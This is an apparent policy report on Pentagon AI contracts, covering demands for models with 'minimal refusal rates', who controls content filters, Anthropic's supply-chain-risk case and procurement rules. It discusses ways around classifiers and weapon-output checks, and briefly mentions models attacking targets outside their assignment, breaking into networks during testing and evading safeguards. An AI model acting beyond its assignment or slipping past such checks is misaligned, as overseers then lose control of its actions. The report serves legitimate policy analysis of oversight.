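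The contract files include a February 27 amendment with a section called "System Oversight", which might answer the question, but the government redacted the whole section. The same amendment places OpenAI engineers with military units, including combatant commands, to help government staff set up and use the system. OpenAI presents its security-cleared engineers as an additional safeguard. They could be one, but staff might also ask them to reduce the system's refusals, since their job is to make it useful.

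OpenAI also claimed that other AI laboratories had "reduced or removed" their safety guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It didn't name them or provide evidence. Anthropic had said publicly that Claude Gov refuses less when it handles classified information, which is consistent with "reduced". In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post from March 2026, thezvi disputes that the guardrails were removed, writing that Claude Gov kept its refusal training and had classifiers that could block requests.

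The court record contradicts the second part of that defense, describing Claude Gov's monitoring as unable to intervene. The record deserves more weight than the blog post because it draws on sworn declarations. But the court also mentions Anthropic's training methods among the protections for Claude and says that some of these protections exist on Claude Gov. Claude Gov thus had some safeguards, though apparently fewer than the commercial model.

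OpenAI repeated its three red lines on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions in a further statement of principles on July 8, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The red lines limit how the model may be used, but they don't indicate how often the military's version refuses a request that falls within those limits.

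### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In March 2026, The Intercept (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor the government would release their contract. The outlet's lawsuit made parts of it public in September, including a clause about refusals.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of the contract, numbered P00003, that expanded the 2025 agreement. It required OpenAI to deliver, among other items, the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". It defined these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

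The clause concerns the model's own refusals, not the platform filter. The Intercept gives an example of what the Pentagon might have wanted to change. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused a request to help prioritize targets for drone strikes.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal" probably meant "little or no safeguards". A narrower reading is that OpenAI should remove mistaken refusals of lawful military work and keep the rest. The released text doesn't show which reading is right, because it gives no target rate and doesn't describe the requests the model should answer.

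Without a set of test questions, nobody could check whether OpenAI had met the requirement, because a model's refusal rate depends on what it is asked. DeepSeek R1, for instance, refused about a quarter of the Army veterans' questions but very few of the multiple-choice questions about military rules. A supplier could report a low or high refusal rate for the same model by choosing different questions.

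#### Did OpenAI agree to it?

There is some evidence that OpenAI did. A separate document, which both OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that the company agreed that day to an expanded version P00003. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final, executed contracts and told it to leave out drafts. None of the released documents is labeled a draft. When the outlet asked whether the file with the clause was the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed version.

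The lawyer withdrew this confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the file "was not the final version of that document" and promised the correct one but gave no date.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase doesn't appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

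Bliss's denial is narrower than Evans's. If OpenAI had accepted the clause on February 6 and removed it on February 27, Bliss's statement would still be true, because the earlier version would no longer be active, but Evans's would be false. The signed page from February 6 shows that OpenAI agreed to a document numbered P00003, but not that this document had the same text as the released file, so it doesn't establish whether OpenAI accepted the clause.

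A clerical error is plausible. Negotiators often exchange several drafts with the same number, and a records office could release the wrong one. But the Pentagon could have ended the dispute by releasing the right one. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, promised The Intercept a full explanation and then stopped responding. OpenAI didn't provide the full contract either. (The Intercept has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, which it disclosed in its report.)

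The dispute is only over whether OpenAI accepted the wording, and it remains open because no corrected version seems to have become public by late November 2026. OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording, which means the Pentagon did at one point ask for a model with minimal refusals.

The February 27 amendment still has a section headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", but the government redacted everything under the heading. Since the heading remains, OpenAI probably still had to work on models for national security, whatever the contract then required of their refusals. OpenAI's promise not to supply models without safety training came a day later and doesn't rule out a special version.

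### Google's filter clause

Google's agreement reportedly deals with filters more directly. According to The Information, a technology news outlet, it requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The Information cited one unnamed source. Reuters relayed the report but added no second source, so its coverage doesn't make the claim better supported.

Google said it provides its commercial models through an API, the interface a customer's software uses to send requests to a model. This suggests that the Pentagon gets the same models as other customers, with the same refusal training. Google's statement is consistent with the reported clause, because commercial customers can also change many of Gemini's filters.

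How much the clause gives the Pentagon depends on what "safety settings and filters" includes. In its public documentation, Google calls Gemini's adjustable filters "safety settings", and any customer can set them. If the clause covers only these filters, it may give the Pentagon little more than technical support, which it might need on a classified network where the usual web console may not be available.

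The clause would matter more if it covered the protections that ordinary customers can't turn off, such as the filter against sensitive personal information. It would go further still if it covered refusals, because Google would have to retrain the model or change its instructions. That would be hard to reconcile with a statement that Google supplies its commercial models.

The report also leaves unclear whether Google could refuse a request. A duty to "help" might mean that Google must make the changes the government decides on, or that the two sides discuss each request. OpenAI claims full discretion over its own safety stack. If both accounts are right, the Pentagon has accepted quite different arrangements with the two companies.

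The contract files don't resolve this. The released documents on Google contain no "System Oversight" section like the one in OpenAI's amendment, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce Google's contract for classified networks, where such a section would be most likely to appear.

### Anthropic's dispute over permitted uses

The department's negotiations with Anthropic were about which uses the contract would permit. But Hegseth's remark in early 2026 that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars" sounds like a complaint about refusals, and news coverage of the dispute often described Anthropic's position as a refusal to remove "guardrails".

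Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy for defense work. By January 2026 the department's version permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In the talks over GenAI.mil, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

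Even if Anthropic had removed every classifier and trained Claude Gov to answer every question, the two written bans would still have applied, and the Pentagon would still have objected to them. Conversely, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have changed Claude Gov's weights or the requests it refused.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

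#### How refusals entered the court case

Refusals became part of the dispute only when the government had to defend the designation. Its lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work, and the district court found no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied with the result.

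The incident shows that a government customer can run into refusals without any disagreement over the contract. A model trained for the public may decline questions about dangerous diseases that CDC staff routinely ask. The two sides resolved the problem without changing Anthropic's position on weapons or surveillance.

The appeals court in Washington counted refusals against Anthropic when it upheld the company's designation as a supply chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court cited cases in which Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved them. The court also held that the government didn't have to show malicious intent. A developer could therefore face the same designation partly because its model mistakenly refused legitimate requests.

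#### The legal position in November 2026

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27, the district court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On September 25, the appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit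 Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The second designation was still in force then, so defense contractors whose government work relies on Claude may have to report that and stop using it.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, defended the designation on CNBC on November 20. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic's terms of service rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. This list is longer than the two restrictions the district court described as the remaining obstacle. Michael may have meant Anthropic's standard terms or an earlier stage of the talks. Either way, he was objecting to written terms, not a filter.

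### xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Much less is known about the other suppliers. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI models inside its secure systems. Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, lists OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) names SpaceX instead of xAI because the two companies merged earlier that year.

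All of these agreements came after Hegseth's memorandum, so they should include "any lawful use" if the department followed its own instructions. He told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the company's concerns. He didn't say whether those vendors had also agreed to loosen their filters or train their models to refuse less.

The released files from xAI's prototype agreement contain no oversight section, but The Intercept was waiting for the company's contract for classified networks, among others. The public version of Grok refused many of the veterans' questions. If the Pentagon's version refuses fewer, xAI must have changed either the model or its instructions.

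Microsoft and Amazon run platforms as well as developing models, so their agreements could also cover the platforms' filters. A contract with Microsoft could give the Pentagon standing approval to turn off Azure's harm filters. Other customers have to apply for that approval. Amazon would have less to concede, since any Bedrock customer can already leave out the content filters. Neither company could promise fewer refusals from another developer's model unless that developer agreed to change it. It isn't publicly known whether their agreements include such terms.

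### The state of the evidence

The table sorts the main claims by the kind of evidence behind them, as of late November 2026. "Documented" claims rest on contract files, court records, official announcements or clauses that OpenAI published itself.

| Company | Documented | Reported or claimed | Denied | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million; permission for "all lawful purposes", with limits on weapons and surveillance; a released file that defines "Mission Models" as having "minimal refusal rates" | OpenAI controls its safety stack and supplies no "guardrails off" models, by its own account | OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the "minimal refusal rates" wording; the Pentagon denies that any active contract contains it | The text of the executed version P00003; what the redacted sections on "Mission Models" and "System Oversight" require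 |
| Google | A 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million | Google must help adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to one unnamed source | Google's statement about commercial models doesn't contradict the clause | Which filters the clause covers; whether Google can decline a request |
| Anthropic | A 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million; written bans on two uses; a monitoring system on Claude Gov that can't block anything | Claude Gov had classifiers that could block requests, according to thezvi | The court record contradicts thezvi's claim | How often Claude Gov refuses military requests; whether the full appeals court will rehear the case |
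| xAI | A 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million; no oversight section in the released files | A 2026 agreement for secure systems | No known denial | Any terms on filters or refusals for classified networks |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Public rules for ordinary customers | 2026 agreements for secure systems | No known denial | Whether the Pentagon has different filter terms from other customers |

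## Who should decide how strict the filters are?

OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack, while Google reportedly has to help adjust its filters when the government asks. Officials, developers and critics have argued since early 2026 over which arrangement is right. They often confuse a filter's threshold, a model's refusals and a written ban on surveillance, and an argument that holds for one may not hold for the others.

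### The case for government control

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, argued for government control days after President Trump banned the company from federal work. iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* quotes him saying that no company would "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed".

Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the head of an AI company. If a developer's rules are stricter than the law, the developer has in effect vetoed something that elected officials allow. The limits on the military would also depend on whose model it happened to buy.

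This argument's weak point is that Congress has passed very few laws on the disputed uses. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Democratic Senator Warren (2026) points out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. The rule that commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force is the department's own directive, which it can rewrite. An agency administrator usually changes the filter thresholds. The democratic argument strongly supports limits written by Congress, but it gives much less support to an administrator who switches off a filter without telling anyone outside the agency.

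The Pentagon has also argued that existing rules already prohibit the uses Anthropic worries about, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. If so, putting the same bans in a contract would seem to add no new restrictions. But a contract would give Anthropic a say in what counts as mass surveillance, and the Pentagon may object to that more than to the ban itself.

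Michael also argued that a model could theoretically "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator broke the contract's terms. He had reviewed contracts for AI models used by commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America, and found dozens of restrictions. He said one ruled out planning an operation that might lead to explosions. He didn't name the supplier, but Claude was then the only model on the department's classified systems.

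The district court in California later found it undisputed that Anthropic can't shut Claude down on those systems. Refusals are a more realistic danger, because they don't require anyone at the company to act. A model may help a staff officer with 30 steps of a plan and then refuse the 31st. The agency can reduce the risk of filter blocks by running old plans through the deployment and loosening the settings before an operation starts. It can find refusals the same way, but it usually needs the developer or another model to remove them.

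The least disputed argument is that developers and platforms wrote their ordinary safeguards for the public. Anthropic itself trained Claude Gov to refuse less often when working with classified material, and Microsoft lets approved customers turn off its harm filters. The two sides disagree little about the analyst's bombing report.

### The case for developer control

Dario Amodei wants to keep Anthropic's limits because Claude is unreliable and surveillance law has gaps. Both reasons also support letting developers decide how strict the filters are. A developer tests its models before release and learns from failures across many customers, while an agency mostly sees its own traffic. A purchasing office probably would not have discovered on its own that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacks targets outside its assignment.

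In joint comments, the digital rights group EFF and other civil liberties groups similarly wrote that many existing legal protections "have not yet caught up" with AI's risks and capabilities, and that the government's definitions of lawful purposes are broad and often opaque (EFF, 2026).

Toh and Ayoub (2026) report in *The Business of Military AI* that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial sources. They argue that much of the data the military buys may include information about Americans that should require a warrant. Before language models, an agency that bought a million such records needed people to make sense of them, which limited this kind of search. Language models greatly reduce the labor required, but the rules on buying the data haven't necessarily changed.

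Developers can also argue that filters can block uses that a promise doesn't prevent. Google's contract with the Pentagon reportedly says that the company's AI "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says this wording has no legal force, so ignoring it wouldn't breach the contract. If anyone could build a filter that blocked those uses, it would be far more effective than this wording.

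Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who criticized the "minimal refusal rates" clause, also objects to leaving these judgments to developers. Under the 2025 contracts, the companies were to give the Pentagon "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about the kind of product they sell. In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf called such self-reporting a conflict of interest and said it was a "subversion of democratic processes" for AI labs to take over decisions about life-or-death risks. She noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their own models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

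Khlaaf had raised a related problem after the Pentagon announced the 2025 awards. xAI had changed Grok's system prompt, and the model then praised Hitler. According to the AI Now Institute, she argued that being able to nudge a model like this gives companies "far too much control over our military systems". Developers can add a bias in the same way they add a safeguard. Testing each new version before use, as the department does with Claude Gov, reduces this risk but may not catch a subtle change.

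Khlaaf doesn't trust the Pentagon to judge alone either. She pointed out that it had just halved the size of its operational testing office, and she wants independent assessments of the companies' claims. Outside testers would help with both sides' weaknesses, since they don't have a product to sell like the companies or an operation to run like the Pentagon.

Developers can also drop their own limits, so a safeguard that depends on a company's policy can end when the policy changes. After employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, Google pledged not to make weapons and let the contract lapse. In 2026 it signed a deal for classified work.

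### Dividing the settings

Amazon already shares some control over the filters on its Nova models with customers. Approved customers can have most of the moderation loosened, but not the protections for children and privacy. A government version could let the agency set the filters for ordinary categories, such as violence, while the developer keeps a fixed minimum, such as blocking help with nerve agents.

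The earlier scoring example about refusal training shows why this division makes sense. Whether a model should answer depends on the share of senders who mean harm and on the penalty for helping one of them. The agency can better estimate the share because it knows its staff, while the developer may know more about the harm a wrong answer could do.

Suppose 0.1% of an agency's vetted staff mean harm. The model should still answer a staff member's question about a roadside bomb if the penalty for helping someone who means harm is 19 points, but not a question about a nerve agent if the penalty is 99,999 points. Vetting the users changes whether the model should answer the first question, but not the second.

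Someone still has to decide what the fixed minimum blocks. If the developer decides alone, it could add domestic surveillance to the blocked uses, and Michael's objection would apply again. If the government can have the minimum lowered on request, it isn't fixed. Congress or an outside body could set it, but either would need to know which requests are dangerous enough to block, and developers hold much of that information.

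The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, proposed a different division of control. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from March, stated that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", but that vendors wouldn't have to retrain the model or alter its weights. *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, concludes that the draft targeted system prompts, safety filters and restrictions on use. Roughly speaking, the government would have controlled the software around the model, while the developer would have kept control of its training.

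That line is hard to apply to an actual refusal. Suppose Claude declines to rank targets because Anthropic trained it to. The draft seems to forbid this refusal because it follows from a policy Anthropic chose, but removing it might take retraining, which the draft didn't require. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, from another law firm, notes that the draft left "discretionary policies" unclear and that safety measures built in during training are difficult to separate or disable cleanly.

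In June, GSA removed the ban on refusals and the vendor's duty to permit "any lawful Government purpose", according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The revised license covered only the work defined in each contract and the product's commercially available features.

### Do the standard categories cover the disputed uses?

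Azure, Amazon and Google have no filter category for surveillance or control of weapons, although much of the argument over filters assumes that the filters hinder mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Azure's categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

Azure's violence filter may catch an openly worded attack plan, and Amazon's Misconduct filter may catch a request that describes illegal spying. Azure's check on prompts that ask a model to identify people in images comes closest to covering surveillance, but it applies only to some models. All of these checks depend on what the text or image shows, so a violence classifier has almost nothing to rate if a model inside a weapon system returns "track 14, priority 1".

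At its strictest level, Azure's violence filter would block the summary of the roadside bombing but would not prevent an agency from carrying out either disputed use.

The Decoder treats Google's promise to adjust its filters as one sign that the Pentagon has more freedom under Google's deal than under OpenAI's. If the promise covers only Gemini's adjustable categories, it makes little difference to surveillance or weapons. Another reported sentence in Google's deal probably matters more, because it denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

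An agency can build a closer match itself. On Amazon Bedrock, an administrator could create a denied topic for "finding people inside the United States from commercial phone data". This rule may stop an analyst who is looking for a former partner, but it won't stop a director who has decided to run a surveillance program, because the agency can delete the rule.

### What a purpose-built classifier could detect

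A developer could train a classifier specifically to detect surveillance. It might look for thousands of phone identifiers in one file, American street addresses, or a request to list everyone who attended a rally. These are real clues, and a classifier could probably learn to recognize them well.

Lawful and unlawful work can look the same to a filter. Suppose one team wants to find Americans who need evacuation from a foreign city under attack, and another wants to track Americans who attended a protest there. Both upload a list of names and a table of phone locations and ask the model to match them. If the requests are worded alike, the classifier has to score them alike, so at any strictness setting it flags the same share of proper requests as improper ones. If 1% of all such requests are improper, only about 1% of its flags will be correct, the same as if it flagged requests at random.

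Real requests usually reveal a little more. In an invented example, an agency sends 10,000 data-matching requests. Of these, 100 are improper, and 30 of those openly state their purpose. The classifier catches 90% of the 30 and flags 2% of everything else, so it finds about 28 of the 100 improper requests and raises 198 false alarms. If staff learn to leave out the purpose, it finds only about 2 of the 100.

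The two teams differ in their authority to do the search, which isn't in the text. Software could require a case number and check it against a list of approved searches before running the match. This would work better than a classifier, but whoever keeps the list would then make the decision. If the office that wants the search also approves it, the check adds little.

Weapons use is easier to restrict in one respect. When a model works as an agent, the software around it can detect where the model tries to send its results. A developer could block any message to a weapon unless a named officer has approved it, without interpreting the message's text. The agency could get around this by having the model write to an ordinary database that the weapon reads later.

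The developer would also need to know which approval to require. Google's contract mentions "appropriate human oversight", but Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told The Information that this doesn't necessarily require a person to be involved between identifying a target and ordering fire. The developer can't turn that phrase into a rule until the parties agree on what it means.

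### The Google employees' objection

On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees, many of them from its AI lab DeepMind, wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai asking him to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. Google signed its agreement the same day. The employees wrote that AI systems "can centralise power" and "do make mistakes", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*.

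Their main argument was that nobody at Google could find out how the military used its models on a classified network. They therefore wrote that the only guarantee was to "reject any classified workloads", and didn't ask for stricter filters or better contract terms. The later court findings on Claude Gov support their concern, because Anthropic can't see the department's prompts either.

Google replied that providing access to its commercial models, with no custom work or model development, was a responsible way to support national security. A spokesperson said the company still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The employees can't tell from this how Google would notice a violation.

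However, a refusal by Google wouldn't have prevented the uses the employees feared, because several competitors were willing to supply the Pentagon. The employees wanted to guarantee that Google "does not become associated with such harms". A joint refusal by several companies would have more force, and more than 900 Google employees had earlier called on their company to support Anthropic's limits.

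The dispute continued after the deal. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts. Google has turned down some military work. For example, it withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources.

### Senator Warren's questions

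In her letter of July 6, 2026, Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of the agreements the Pentagon announced in May with eight companies (the eighth was Oracle). She asked for answers by July 20, unclassified as far as possible.

Warren asked what safeguards the contracts contain against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and whether they allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". She also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyze bulk data about Americans or to help select targets, how it checks the accuracy of targeting information, and whether it had given any supplier terms that it didn't offer Anthropic.

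She had already written in March, and in July she complained that the department had given no details beyond the permission for all "lawful operational use". The Intercept's lawsuit made some of the contract text public two months later.

None of Warren's questions mentions content filters or refusal rates. That fits her concern with surveillance and weapons, which the filters mostly don't cover. But Congress could get a complete answer about safeguards and still not learn which filters the military has turned off, or of any request for models that refuse less.

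### What laws and procurement rules require

GSA issued the final version of its clause on September 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 19. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors have seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that decreases "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". They must also report changes that degrade performance, which might include an update that makes a model refuse much more often.

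The clause overrides the vendor's commercial terms where they conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The government may test the model with its own benchmarks and suspend its use at any time. An agency could therefore test the model on its own lawful but sensitive questions, though the right to test doesn't entitle it to have the refusals removed.

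These rules apply to GSA's contracts, so the Pentagon's direct agreements with developers probably fall outside them. In October the Pentagon issued separate guidance on "unbiased AI". MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* explains that Pentagon buyers may ask about content moderation, safeguards and other controls on a model's output. Asking can help an agency learn which filters it is buying, but not how to set them.

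Congress has concentrated on security. The defense policy law for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to write rules against tampering, data poisoning and accidental data exposure, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would go further. It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took autonomous action that nobody had requested, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). The bill was still a proposal in October 2026.

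The table shows who would have to report a change or a problem.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSA clause | The contractor | A material weakening of safety guardrails | Within 7 calendar days |
| GSA clause | The contractor | A new or replacement model | 30 calendar days before the change |
| Pentagon guidance of October 2026 | The contractor, if the buyer asks | Content moderation and other output controls | During the purchase or the contract |
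| Banks–Gillibrand bill (proposed) | Large AI contractors | Material vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior | Within 7 days of finding that the issue is material |

The 30-day rule described in Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) gives an agency time to check whether a new model refuses different requests than the old one did.

All of these duties fall on the contractor. If the counterterrorism office's own administrator turns off the violence filter, the contractor probably has nothing to report, because its product hasn't changed. The final GSA clause requires an audit trail, but MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes it as a summary of the steps a system records while producing an answer. That summary wouldn't necessarily show who changed a filter or why.

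The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap for armed forces. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it doesn't set filter levels for them or require a record of changes.

An American agency could close the gap without waiting for Congress. Each time it changed a filter, it could record the old and new settings, the date, the reason and who approved the change, and give its inspector general access to the record. This wouldn't settle whether the Pentagon or a developer should have the final say, but it would let someone outside the office check how the agency had used its existing control over the filters.
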